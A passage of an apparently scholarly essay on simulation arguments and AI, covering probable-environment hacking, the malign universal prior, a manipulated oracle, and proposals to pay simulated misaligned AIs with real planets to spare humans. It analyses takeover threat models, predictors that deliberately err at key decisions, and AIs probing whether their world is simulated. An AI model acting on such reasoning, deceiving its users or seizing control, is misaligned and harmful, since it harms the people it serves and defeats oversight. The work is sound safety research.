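The AI's conclusion depends heavily on what the 10% measures. In Thomas's calculation, it is the AI's credence that copies exist, given that it is real. If an AI instead starts with an overall credence of 10% that copies exist and divides it equally among the 101 instances in that world, its q is 0.1 × 100/101, or about 9.9%. Running a million copies instead of 100 would barely change this figure, which can never exceed 10%, but would raise the odds of being simulated in Thomas's calculation to 100,000 to 1. A simulator with a large computer therefore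 has much more influence over an AI that reasons as Thomas does. Thomas has a good reason for conditioning on being real, since our knowledge of computing power is evidence about base reality only if we live there. But under his method, an AI that began by thinking simulations unlikely ends up 92% sure that they exist when the number of copies is 100.

One can also resist the argument by finding further evidence that one is real. Thomas's example is that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. A simulator would probably not compute so many empty galaxies, so anyone who knows that the galaxies exist has a strong reason to think they themselves are not simulated. But if we know only that the universe looks vast, this evidence is weak, because simulating the appearance of stars takes little computation. Thomas tentatively thinks that it may be reasonable for someone to assign high odds to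 being simulated even if they are real and their evidence, strictly speaking, supports their being real.

In 2026, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considered the more direct objection that rational people give negligible credence from the outset to scenarios in which their experiences radically deceive them. He calls this a little too quick, because if Chalmers is right, a simulated person's ordinary beliefs about tables and trees can be true, and a simulation isn't the sort of deception that the objection rules out.

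Thomas shows that discovering how many simulations people run need not raise an AI's q. If base reality runs 100 simulated worlds and each of them runs 100 more, then 10,000 of the 10,101 worlds are at the bottom of the hierarchy and contain no simulations. Finding simulations is therefore, if anything, a sign that one is not at the bottom. He notes that the case may be different if the simulations contain duplicates of the person who finds them, because that person is then in Dr. Evil's position. A simulator who wants to influence a particular AI should therefore run copies of that AI in its exact situation and make sure the AI has reason to believe they exist.

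### A superintelligence far away

The simulator can be far from the AI. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, describes an attack by a superintelligence in a remote part of the universe. The superintelligence simulates many copies of an AI that is on Earth, or many AIs that the one on Earth cannot tell apart from itself. If the AI on Earth works out that this is happening, the most likely cause of its camera images becomes the superintelligence's computer rather than Earth, and the superintelligence can decide what else is true inside that computer. Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking". He credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with noticing the security problem and Nelson with an earlier, less general version.

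He expects the attack to succeed by default if three conditions hold:

- the AI reasons about what causes its perceptions, and treats itself as a physical system that something else might be running;
- it thinks that distant superintelligences probably care what happens in our part of the universe and use a logical decision theory, which means that they choose as if their choice also settled what others predict about them;
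- a change in its beliefs about its environment can redirect its goals.

The condition about decision theory is needed because the superintelligence never interacts with the AI directly and can influence it only through the AI's own model of what the superintelligence will do. A superintelligence with a logical decision theory takes this into account, and runs the copies because an AI that models it well will then predict that it runs them. The superintelligence would rather not run the copies and still have the AI believe in them, but running them takes few resources compared with what it could gain, which is control of everything that AIs like ours would otherwise control.

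Goals that refer to the causes of perceptions meet the remaining condition most easily. Suppose developers tell an AI to do what its programmers really want, and it takes "my programmers" to mean whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it becomes nearly certain that a distant superintelligence causes them, then "my programmers" refers to whatever the superintelligence has set up to produce those keystrokes. The AI may hand over the Earth while sincerely trying to obey the people who built it. Of the three readings of "paperclip", the cause reading has the same weakness. An AI that wants metal in base reality keeps its goal, though it may still draw the wrong conclusions about how to achieve it.

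One safeguard that Arbital proposes is a check that depends on a perception rather than on the AI's beliefs about where the perception came from. If a signal on a certain wire makes the AI stop, its developers can send that signal themselves, and it will arrive whatever the AI believes about distant simulators. This is an unusual case in which a rule about perceptions is safer than a goal about the world. Yudkowsky mainly recommends that an AI with limited duties not think about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano replied that this seems futile, since humans can already imagine such scenarios and a sophisticated AI will too.

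### Learning from failed predictions

Christiano was more optimistic that ordinary methods would prevent the problem. In the discussion under the Arbital page, he distinguished a weak regime, in which the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations and people correct them, from a strong regime, in which those beliefs are so firm that it could make tens of thousands of errors. He regarded the strong regime as a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should have noticed the pattern.

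Suppose an AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation whose operator interferes at half of all important moments. For this AI, the odds that it is simulated are about 100,000 to 1. Each important moment that passes without interference halves those odds, so after 17 such moments the AI thinks it is more likely to be real than simulated.

An unsigned reply on the page objected that a superintelligence could actually run a million copies of the AI. The AI's belief that it is probably one of the copies would then not be an error, so a method that removes only false beliefs would not remove it. Christiano answered that giving equal credence to every observer is a critical failure of learning, and that calling such beliefs true or false already assumes too much philosophy.

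*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes at length a later argument by Wei Dai that makes the disagreement more precise. Simulators can stop each batch of copies soon after interfering with it, then start a new batch from the original AI's current state. At the hundredth important moment, a million new copies all remember 99 moments at which nothing happened. The original has the same memories, so they are no evidence against being a copy. An AI that counts instances will predict interference every time. At each moment, this prediction is right for the million copies and wrong for the original, so after the hundredth moment the original has been wrong a hundred times in a row.

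Christiano's AI ignores how many copies there are and trusts whichever way of predicting has worked so far. The original soon stops expecting interference, and each of the million copies makes one mistake at the end of its short existence. Neither policy is better for all instances, so developers have to choose whose mistakes matter. They live in the same world as the original, so they have an obvious reason to prefer the policy that serves it.

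Learning protects an AI less against a simulator's threats than against its promises. As Wyeth observes in the discussion of his post, an AI that has done what a simulator wanted will notice if the promised reward never comes, but an AI that obeyed because of a threat never finds out what would have happened if it had refused.

The weak regime isn't safe either. Christiano himself pointed out that the few errors might occur in every prediction system at the same time and persist until a person intervenes. A single error could be enough if it leads people to give up something they cannot take back.

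### Programs that contain simulators

Christiano had also argued that the same trouble arises for the universal prior, the rule by which AIXI halves a program's weight for every additional bit of length. A program's running time does not affect its weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument. The shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might compute our whole universe and pick out that person. Or it might compute a simpler universe in which intelligent life evolves, discovers that others make predictions with this prior, and simulates them. The inhabitants could send correct predictions until an important decision comes up and then send a false one. This would not make the program any longer, because the inhabitants themselves choose to deceive.

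Xu guesses that a suitable universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify, while the observations of someone using the prior for an important decision contain perhaps a million. The universe's inhabitants may also care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they could try to predict, and about one decision in a thousand within these. By concentrating on such targets, they could multiply their weight by a billion or more, which makes up for about 30 bits of program length. Xu argues that simulators with different values would not necessarily cancel one another out, because the simplest of their universes may dominate, or a hundred equal rivals could each exert influence in a random 1% of cases.

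Wyeth had been sceptical of these arguments. He thought the universal prior weighs hypotheses correctly, so if it gives simulators serious weight, people should too, and there is no attack. At a conference in 2025, other researchers persuaded him that the prior makes an identifiable mistake. It does not assume that the agent runs on a computer. Under the prior, the agent's observations could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program that computes our universe needs extra bits to pick out a thinking machine on an inhabited planet. Simulators who run only decision makers have already made that selection, so their programs need almost no extra bits for it. The prior therefore gives simulators more weight than an agent that knows it is a machine should give them.

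Wyeth still thinks the argument probably fails in practice. For it to work, the simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can barely reason about. Their influence should also decline over time, because moments with short descriptions run out. At most about two million moments can have a description of 20 bits or less, so an AI that expects interference at such moments will eventually see most of them pass. But he concedes this could take many years.

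One of his commenters defended a version of the prior that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Over its whole existence, such a predictor's total error, measured in bits, is at most the length of the best program available to it. Another commenter replied that this limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A program with its own aims could predict perfectly for years, then deliberately err on the one decision that matters to those aims. This is Christiano's weak regime again, and limiting the number of errors doesn't solve the problem.

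### The manipulated oracle

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, shows that the argument does not depend on the universal prior. He imagines that humanity has a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Neighbouring aliens are demanding territory. The humans ask how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, the humans would win a war and would regret giving in.

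But the oracle reasons that moments like this are rare in base reality and take little computation to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It thinks the most likely reason for such a simulation is to influence oracles like itself. It also decides that the values common among civilisations that might do this are closer to the aliens' than to the humans'. Simulators with those values would show the President disapproving after a war and approving after a concession. The oracle therefore predicts that a concession will lead to approval, and the humans give in.

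Suppose the true chance of approval is 90% after a war and 20% after a concession, and that there are a million copies of the oracle and one original:

| Chance of observing approval | War | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| If the oracle is real | 90% | 20% |
| If the oracle is a copy | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all instances | 0.00009% | 99.99992% |

The simulators need far fewer than a million copies. With only one, the averages are 45% for war and 60% for concession, and the oracle already gives the wrong advice.

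Matolcsi finds two mistakes in this way of deciding. The first is that the oracle's credence may be wrong for the people who asked. Many of the simulations that take the fewest resources contain only the oracle and its inputs. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens can rule these out, since he exists, but the oracle's only evidence of him is a sentence that a simulator could have written. The humans could correct this by having the oracle assume that they are as real as it is, but that wouldn't be enough, because simulating the whole Earth may also take few resources compared with what is at stake.

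Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was asking for probabilities at all. The humans care about the outcome of the crisis, which matters vastly more if the crisis is real. But they asked about observations, so it makes no difference to the answer whether the President who approves governs a galaxy or exists for a few seconds in a computer. In this respect the oracle is like a perceptual agent, even though the people it advises are not.

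A commenter suggested an oracle that aims to give accurate answers to its makers in base reality and is indifferent to its accuracy in simulations. It would report the figures in the first row of the table. The design should work if designers can specify "base reality" correctly, which is the same task as specifying metal paperclips. Matolcsi agreed with another commenter that training would not produce an oracle like the one in his story, and he doubts the argument will matter much in the near future.

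### Weighting by stakes

An agent that chooses for itself can use the same probabilities and reach a different decision. Let a real choice matter S times as much as a simulated one. War gains 0.7 × S if the agent is real, because it raises the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 90%, and it loses 1 for each of the N copies. War is therefore better if

0.7 × S > N.

With N at a million and S at 10¹², the left side is 700,000 times the right. The simulators have convinced the agent, with a credence of 99.9999%, that it is in a simulation, but it still acts as it did before. They would need more than 700 billion copies to change its behavior.

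This is the condition N × L > G from the debate on deterrence, with G now enormous. S is large because a real war decides who controls whole regions of space, while a simulated war affects only whatever the simulator has set aside for it. The paperclip AI is the extreme case, in which no value of N is enough unless copies can affect real paperclips.

Matolcsi applies the reasoning to himself. While writing the post, he thought it likely that he was in a short simulation of someone thinking about simulations, and he thought there was a decent chance that a message of thanks would appear in the sky before it ended. But if a friend had offered him a $100 bet on whether the message would appear, he would have declined. Money is worthless in a simulation that is about to end and worth most in base reality, so he bets as if he were in base reality.

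The defence suits an agent that cares about how the world goes, but an agent that cares about what happens to itself, like Dr. Evil, remains vulnerable because its own suffering is as bad in a small simulation as anywhere else. Matolcsi says he has no good answer for selfish agents, and suspects that caring about "this me" and not about one's other copies may be incoherent.

### When the weighting fails

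The factor of 10¹² assumes that simulated choices have small consequences. A simulator can change this by making something in the outer world depend on what a copy does. Matolcsi replies in a footnote that a real choice in that large outer universe would matter even more, so real choices still outweigh simulated ones overall. This seems right on average, but it doesn't protect an AI whose own universe is small. Suppose its real choice is worth 7 × 10¹¹, as above, and it gives a 1% chance to simulators who control 10²⁰ and will stake a millionth of it on the copies' answers. The expected amount at stake in their universe is then about 10¹², which is more than its real choice is worth, so the AI should do what they want.

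The number of copies does not affect this result. If a simulator stakes R in total and divides it among N copies, each copy can gain or lose R/N, and the total is N × R/N = R for any N. A simulator can therefore influence an oracle with a few copies that take few resources to run, but to influence an agent that weighs stakes, it must commit resources that the agent values. Matolcsi considers this "a fair deal" and thinks that it should influence an AI's decisions. The debate since 2024 about compensating simulated AIs addresses what such a deal would involve.

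Offers of this kind may be dishonest, and the weighting makes an agent sensitive to very large ones. One commenter compared it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a small sum and claims to control rewards so vast that paying seems justified even if the stranger is almost certainly lying. The usual answer is that without evidence, a simulator who wants one thing is no more likely than one who wants the opposite. Matolcsi replied that nearly all simulators would agree on asking people to hand power to an AI whose job is to work out what possible simulators want and give it to them. His reply weakens the usual answer but doesn't refute it, because it assumes that an AI could learn something about the simulators' values. Another commenter doubted that any amount of computing power would make that possible.

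Bounded utility, which made an AI easier to deter, also weakens this defence. If an AI's utility lies between 0 and 1, and a good result inside a simulation is worth 0.001, S is at most 1,000, however large the real universe is. If war gains 0.7 when the AI is real, 1,000 copies are enough to outweigh it, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Bostrom meant anthropic capture for AIs of roughly this kind. Unbounded goals therefore protect an AI from large numbers of copies that take few resources to run, but expose it to extravagant promises, and bounded goals do the reverse. A bounded goal that gives no value to anything inside a simulation avoids both problems, except that a simulator can still satisfy it in the outer world with few resources.

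The weighting also fails if the weights are undefined. In an infinite universe, an AI may have infinitely many real instances and infinitely many copies, which leaves both N and S undefined. Thomas avoids this problem by assuming finite populations. Matolcsi provisionally gives less weight to universes with longer descriptions, and weights the moments within each universe in the same way. He finds the weighting of moments very odd. It gives more weight to people near a conspicuous landmark, because they are easier to describe. For this reason, a friend who accepts it told him that humanity benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe.

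A factor of 10¹² corresponds to about 40 bits, so a programming language in which the simulators' universe has a description 40 bits shorter than ours would cancel the whole advantage of being real. A commenter on Wyeth's post described how simulators might exploit this. If an AI's prior favours their universe by too much, they can offer it a small share of that universe in return for all of its own, and it will consider this a good trade. An error of only 10 bits would make the AI accept about a thousandth of the share it should require. The AI can't correct this error from experience as long as the copies see exactly what the original sees.

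In discussion, Matolcsi thought it plausible that there is an objective measure of how real each part of reality is. A commenter thought choosing a measure is more like choosing one's ethics, though some choices would be much more natural than others. If the commenter is right, an AI and a simulator could agree on how many copies exist and still disagree about whether the real choice matters more.

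Matolcsi went further in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. In this 2026 post, he argues that neither formal priors nor betting odds give a clear meaning to the probability of being in a simulation. He uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers toss a coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each waking. Each time she wakes, she can have a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a chocolate with probability p. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If two identical forgotten experiences are only as good as one, she needs

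½ = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²),

which gives p of about 0.38. Her betting odds on a coin depend on what she thinks a repeated experience is worth.

Likewise, if a million identical pleasant experiences are worth no more than one, an AI with a million copies would have no preference between a treat for every simulated instance and a treat for the real one. Its betting odds would be even, and a simulator couldn't change them by running more copies. Betting on something far more remote, such as a new happy planet, doesn't help either, because the bettor has to say whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi therefore declines to give a probability, asks which action is better, and mostly acts as if he were in base reality.

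A commenter replied that this is a case against particular theories of probability, not probability itself. An agent can keep its credence that it is in a simulation about to end and note that nothing it does there has value. This reply seems sufficient for the paperclip AI, but it doesn't determine how much weight an AI that values things both inside and outside simulations should give to each.

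## Paying a simulated AI in the outer world: the debate since 2024

To influence an AI that weighs stakes, a simulator must commit resources the AI values. Since 2024, LessWrong users have debated a specific plan to give real planets to an AI that spares its simulated humans. The plan was a response to an earlier post by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who joined the debate and changed his mind about part of it.

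### Soares's case against a bargain

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) argues against the hope that a misaligned superintelligence would leave humanity a few stars because it uses a logical decision theory, which takes into account other agents' predictions of its choice. Such an agent cooperates to get more of what it wants, not out of fellow feeling. If someone puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another without trying to predict the agent's choice, the agent takes both boxes. Likewise, a paperclip-maximizing AI will spare humans only if it expects more paperclips as a result.

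He rejects a plan to ask the AI for half the reachable universe and use that half to run many copies of it, rewarding the cooperative ones with 1% of the universe. If the AI refuses, it gets the whole universe. If it agrees, it gets 50% plus 1%, or 51%. The number of copies is irrelevant, because humans can run them only if the AI has already handed over the resources.

Another plan is to build an AI that cares only about its own sensory input, and to run copies of it that get no reward if they betray people. Soares calls this a threat, which he expects a well-designed agent to ignore, and adds that it would not influence an AI that cares about the external world. He also sees no reason why whoever runs a simulation would reward an AI for being nice rather than for something else, such as making corkscrews.

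### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi, who published his story of the manipulated oracle later the same year, agrees with most of this. But in his *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), the payment comes from worlds where humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and then settle a large part of the universe, rather than from resources that the AI hands over.

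In those worlds, people use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computers can't produce simulations that convincing, people could use physical planets surrounded by fake stars.

When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. It should stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It should also rewrite its own code so that it lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the outer world. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it, and the best it can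 expect is a server to run on.

A threat to switch off a copy of the paperclip AI fails because L is zero, but giving the AI ten real planets would increase the number of real paperclips. The AI still places no value on anything inside the simulation, but it has a reason to cooperate because a copy's behaviour now affects the outer world.

Soares had also objected that nobody could specify what they wanted from such a bargain precisely enough for an AI to deliver it. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what the simulators will reward, much as it predicted during training what people would approve of. He would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving everyone alone, and subtract from them in proportion to the number of people it killed. He would still give it two if some people survive in freedom, or if it kills everyone but runs scans of their brains in a virtual world. Improvements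 that people approve of could earn it another ten. "Leave people alone" is vague, but an AI could misread it in fewer ways than a request for the best possible future.

The plan soon entered the wider discussion of AI takeover. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* and Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, both from 2025, link to it, as does a February 2026 post on whether reward-seeking AIs will respond to distant incentives.

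### When the AI should accept

Let q be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation that pays. Sparing Earth costs it c if it is real and earns it k if it is simulated, both measured in planets' worth of paperclips. A copy that spares simulated people gives up nothing real, so the AI should comply when

qk > (1 − q)c.

With c = 1 and k = 10, q must be above 1/11, or about 9%.

To find q, let p be the total weight of the worlds where humans succeed and 1 − p the weight of those where an AI takes over. If each successful world runs N simulations, the odds that the AI is a copy are pN to 1 − p, and the condition becomes

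pNk > (1 − p)c.

Suppose p is 0.01 and c is 1:

| Copies (N) | Planets per copy (k) | pNk | (1 − p)c | Does the AI comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 | No |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | Yes |

The total stake here must exceed 99 planets, so one copy that earns ten is not enough. As before, only the total matters, so a hundred copies that earn ten each have the same effect as one that earns a thousand. Soares makes this point when he says that the number of simulations doesn't matter to the argument.

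Under this condition, the planets that humans give the AI, weighted by p, must be worth more to it than the planets it gives up, so humans always end up with fewer planets on average. Matolcsi accepts this and says the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who values twice as many flourishing planets twice as much. It suits people who care far more about keeping Earth than about having one more planet among billions. The AI in the example values every planet equally, and this difference in values makes the trade possible.

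### How much weight the successful worlds have

Soares's main doubt is about p. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success might think that the outcome is still open, or that it is already settled but we don't know which way. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches with different weights. If success was never realistic from our current position, humanity fails in nearly all branches, even if a well-informed person today would put the chance at 20%.

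He illustrates this with a world that is 75 even-odds coincidences away from success. The successful branches then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³, and survivors would have to hand over nearly 4 × 10²² stars, roughly all they could reach, for each star the AI gives up. He chose 75 to produce this result, though the number is sometimes taken for his estimate. By the same reasoning, survivors would have to hand over only about three millionths of what they own for Earth alone, which has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass.

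Matolcsi thinks p is far larger than this. He also sees no reason to start counting from the present, because the payers could come from any civilisation that is similar enough to ours and would make the same kind of promise, including one that split from ours 200 years ago. Soares agrees that earlier branches do better, since small accidents fifty years ago would have led to different people being born, but he objects that those distant survivors also have many more lost civilisations to save. Matolcsi answers that only the ratio of successful worlds to failed ones matters. The condition above supports him if the survivors are willing to help civilisations less like their own.

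Another commenter on Matolcsi's post argued from Soares's own career that quantum randomness can affect humanity's chances by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. The commenter supposed that Soares's work on AI safety makes a takeover less likely by one part in ten billion, and that a little quantum randomness decided whether he would be born. Soares replied that his work matters in the worlds that are not already lost. He guessed that if ours is lost, saving it now would take more than 75 lucky coincidences, but said he hadn't thought about this in detail.

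The AI also has to decide before it knows how often civilisations like ours succeed. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that they almost always succeed and an 80% chance that they almost never do. It should then use a p of about 0.2, and 1,000 planets are plenty. If it investigates first and discovers that they almost never succeed, p falls to almost zero and it refuses, so the approved behaviour has to come before the investigation. But an AI that has learned from a lot of human writing may already know a good deal about how competent people are.

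Matolcsi suggests other ways to make a low estimate less reliable. The simulators could show some copies an unusually incompetent humanity, so that an AI in a hopeless-looking world would suspect that better-organised humans are running it. They could place others in a small universe, to suggest that there are greater resources outside. They could also tamper with a copy's calculation of the odds. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a 2025 reply to Soares, proposes simulations in which mathematics and logic appear different, so that the simulations contain no evidence of the outside world. But an AI that can't trust its own arithmetic has equally little reason to trust the calculation that favours complying.

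Several civilisations could also insure one another. One commenter on Matolcsi's post imagines three planets, each with a 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Their inhabitants agree that any who succeed will spend a thousandth of their resources on saving the others. If the outcomes are independent, all three fail only one time in eight, so everyone's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. If the three always succeed or fail together, the agreement achieves nothing. Soares expects the outcomes to be largely correlated. He also thinks that more competent civilisations would exclude one like ours, as an insurance pool would refuse a heavy smoker who already has a large tumour. The commenter replies that everyone would want the agreement if they didn't yet know how competent they were.

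### The cost of a year's delay

So far, c has covered only one planet. But the fastest way to settle the universe may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes. Sparing people would then also delay the AI. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards us, the loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million, on his assumption that they are at least 100 million light years away.

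He thinks people could easily set aside a ten-millionth of their resources for payments. If successful humans and a victorious AI control equally large regions, the smallest p for which that budget is enough depends heavily on what the AI gives up:

| What sparing Earth costs | Share of reachable resources | Smallest sufficient p |
|---|---|---|
| The matter in Earth | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| One star | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
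| One year, no rival aliens | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2% |
| One year, with rival aliens | 10⁻⁸ | 9% |

If the AI gives up only the planet, humans can offer it enough in return at almost any p that anyone has proposed. If it also loses a year, p can't be tiny. Matolcsi concedes that the trade becomes difficult if p is around one in a billion and sparing people delays the AI by a year. He suggests that a careful AI might spend that year thinking anyway, before it launches probes it could lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars.

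The payments do little to protect people during the takeover. Under his proposed payments, an AI that killed half of humanity would lose about five of its ten planets. It would accept that loss if the attack made it even slightly more likely to win the whole universe. He says the plan wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if they helped it win.

### Not knowing who is paying

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't know what the simulators reward, and equal offers for opposite behaviour would cancel out, as in the usual answer to Pascal's mugging. Matolcsi expects an imbalance because a simulation of Earth just before advanced AI arrives is of special interest to the descendants of people who lived through that time. Many people living then were afraid that an AI would kill their families, and some wrote down what they would give to prevent it. He wrote his post partly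 to give a future AI this evidence.

One commenter asked whether we should therefore be kind to crows, in case their descendants might have taken over the world and would reward us for it. Matolcsi doubts that such beings would care much about crows, because no crow ever worried about losing to the primates and wished that someone would promise the primates a reward for mercy.

Successful humans may know as little about the AI. They have to decide which goals to spend resources on, but Soares points out that the AI that took over elsewhere might have wanted giant gold obelisks. Not knowing the goal doesn't matter if the simulators draw goals at random in the right proportions, for the same reason it didn't matter in Nelson's plan, but they might get the proportions wrong.

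Suppose half of all real misaligned AIs want paperclips and half want staples, while the simulators divide their payments equally among a thousand possible goals. Paperclip AIs then make up half of those that give something up but receive only a thousandth of the payments, so the total payment has to be 500 times as large to persuade them. Every doubling of the number of useless goals doubles the required payment again, and Soares thought the simulators could easily be wrong by 50 doublings or more.

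Matolcsi replied that this matters only if the AI knows more than the simulators. If the AI is as unsure as they are about which of the thousand goals real AIs have, it gives its own goal a one in a thousand chance of arising in reality, and the two factors of a thousand cancel. Soares conceded this point after a private discussion. He also accepted that simulators could avoid guessing by finding a real civilisation in their own territory that was about to build a misaligned AI.

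Soares then argued that simulation was no longer needed. Instead of hiding and giving an AI two stars for leaving one to its makers, the aliens could reveal themselves, buy the makers from it for one star and add another as a gift. The AI would only need to have kept a record of the makers' brains. He expects such a sale to turn out strange rather than pleasant, since the buyers would have their own purposes. Matolcsi still wants to run simulations, to give an AI that sees no friendly aliens nearby a reason to behave well.

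### Whether the successful humans would pay

The successful humans face the same commitment problem as the people in Nelson's plan, since the danger has passed by the time they have to give up resources. Replying to a comment on his post, Soares guessed that they would rather keep the resources, because one big universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones. Another commenter found this "astronomically wrong" and said that a tiny fraction of the universe would nearly satisfy the commenter's own preferences.

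Matolcsi points out that not everyone has to agree. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it, which is his upper estimate of the share that a year's delay would lose. But p also matters, so in practice more people would have to contribute.

Some commenters doubted that anyone today can bind their future self. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. A critic replied that future people whose values are linear in resources would see giving up even this small fraction as a real loss.

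The AI doesn't need certainty, though. If it thinks there is a probability r that successful humans will pay, it should comply when

r × pNk > (1 − p)c.

If r is 0.5, the humans have to offer twice as much, which makes little difference when the offer has a wide margin. After the discussion, Matolcsi dropped the idea of a binding commitment because others might exploit it. Instead, he promised to remember how frightening the time before had been and to argue for the payments unless someone finds a serious reason against them.

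Survivors might also prefer to use the money as several commenters suggested, by simulating people who are about to die, taking them out of the simulation and letting them live in the outer world. This needs no cooperation from any AI. It would satisfy someone who wants these people to go on living somewhere, but not someone who wants the real Earth to survive in the worlds where an AI has won.

### Offers and threats

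Soares argues that an agent that gives in to threats will attract more of them. He says that for a threat to work, the simulators must be able to tell that the AI will not give in and still be willing to spend resources on punishing it. If they make the threat only because it might succeed, an AI that refuses on principle gives them no reason to make it.

The ten planets are an offer by the test applied to Nelson's plan, because successful humans would otherwise have run no copies and made no extra paperclips. The paperclip AI can therefore accept the planets even if it rejects every threat. Matolcsi adds the server for uncooperative copies so that other kinds of AI will also be glad to have been created.

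The line is less clear for an AI that cares about the average quality of experience across all its instances. Most copies that refuse would have worse experiences than the real AI, so running them lowers the average. Soares considers the plan a threat to such an AI. A paperclip AI is easier to bargain with here because it doesn't care what its copies perceive.

Another commenter compared the deal to a bet offered by someone who has already seen how the coin landed, because the simulators know that the AI is simulated and the AI doesn't. But in an ordinary rigged bet, the better-informed party wins. Here the simulators give up planets, and whatever a real AI gives up goes to people on Earth who know no more than it does. The comparison is a good reason to distrust simulators who might not keep their promise, but it doesn't show that an honest offer is unfair.

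### Causal and updateless agents

Soares and several other participants assume that a superintelligence will have an updateless decision theory. Such an AI chooses the policy that seemed best before it had observed anything, and follows it even when it can see that it is in a losing position. It counts the payments to all its copies, wherever they are. Humans don't need to simulate such an AI if they can predict it accurately by other means, because they can pay for the policy they predict.

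An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its own action causes. If humans predict its behaviour without creating any copies, it knows that it isn't a copy and that nothing it does can cause a payment, so it refuses. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over may well reason this way, so he wants to run the simulations. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* supports his caution by noting that even if other decision theories maximise expected utility by their own standards, the agents who use them won't necessarily be the ones that acquire resources.

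The division of a fixed payment can then matter. With p at 0.01 and 1,000 planets to give away, four kinds of agent would respond as follows:

| How the AI decides | 100 copies, 10 planets each | 1 copy, 1,000 planets |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless, adds up all payments | Complies | Complies |
| Causal, more copies raise its credence | Complies (q = 50.3%) | Complies (q = 1%) |
| Causal, credence stays at 1% however many copies exist | Refuses | Complies |
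| Acts on whichever possibility is likelier | Complies | Refuses |

The agent in the third row divides its 1% among the copies, as in the alternative to Thomas's calculation. With a hundred copies, it expects to gain 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 planets by complying, less than the 0.99 it expects to lose. The agent in the last row is like Hibbard's, which uses only its most probable model. Matolcsi prefers many small payments because they also persuade agents that respond to the chance of being simulated rather than to expected value. But no single way of dividing the payment works for every agent, and simulators who don't know which kind of agent they face would have to try several.

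The AI also might not think about any of this. Matolcsi notes that some people are very shrewd in politics but would never give up a real planet for a reward from simulators they have not seen. An AI with the same attitude might be able to take over, and the deal would then protect no one, even though accepting it would be in the AI's interest.

### Counter-simulations

An AI that has taken over could run simulations too. A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that if AIs are much more likely to win than humans, they would have far more resources for this, on average, than humans would. Such an AI could fill its part of the universe with copies of its younger self that pursue their goals undisturbed. A young AI would then think it is probably in one of these simulations rather than one run by humans.

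Suppose p is 0.01 and each successful human world runs 100 copies and pays ten planets for each. Each victorious AI runs M counter-simulations and pays them nothing in the outer world. The weights are then 1 for the copies that humans run, 0.99 for the real AIs and 0.99M for the counter-simulations. Without counter-simulations, q is about 50%. With M = 1,000, it falls to about 0.1%.

If the AI used the rule qk > (1 − q)c without thinking, it would now refuse. But that rule assumes that an AI outside the paying simulations is real and loses a planet by complying. A copy in a counter-simulation neither gains nor loses any real paperclips, whatever it does. The paperclip AI should therefore compare only the other two cases, and M drops out:

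0.01 × 100 × 10 > 0.99 × 1.

The left side remains 10, so the AI still complies. Rewarding the copies with real paperclips wouldn't help the victorious AI either. It would have used those resources to make paperclips anyway, so the total would stay the same.

A perceptual agent responds differently. Suppose its lifetime reward is between 0 and 1. Human simulators give a reward of 1 to copies that spare people and 0 to the others. A real AI gets 1 if it takes everything and 0.99 if it spares Earth. The counter-simulations give 1 to copies that take over and 0 to those that hold back.

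| | No counter-simulations | 1,000 per victorious AI |
|---|---|---|
| World-state agent, weighted gain from complying | 10 | 10 |
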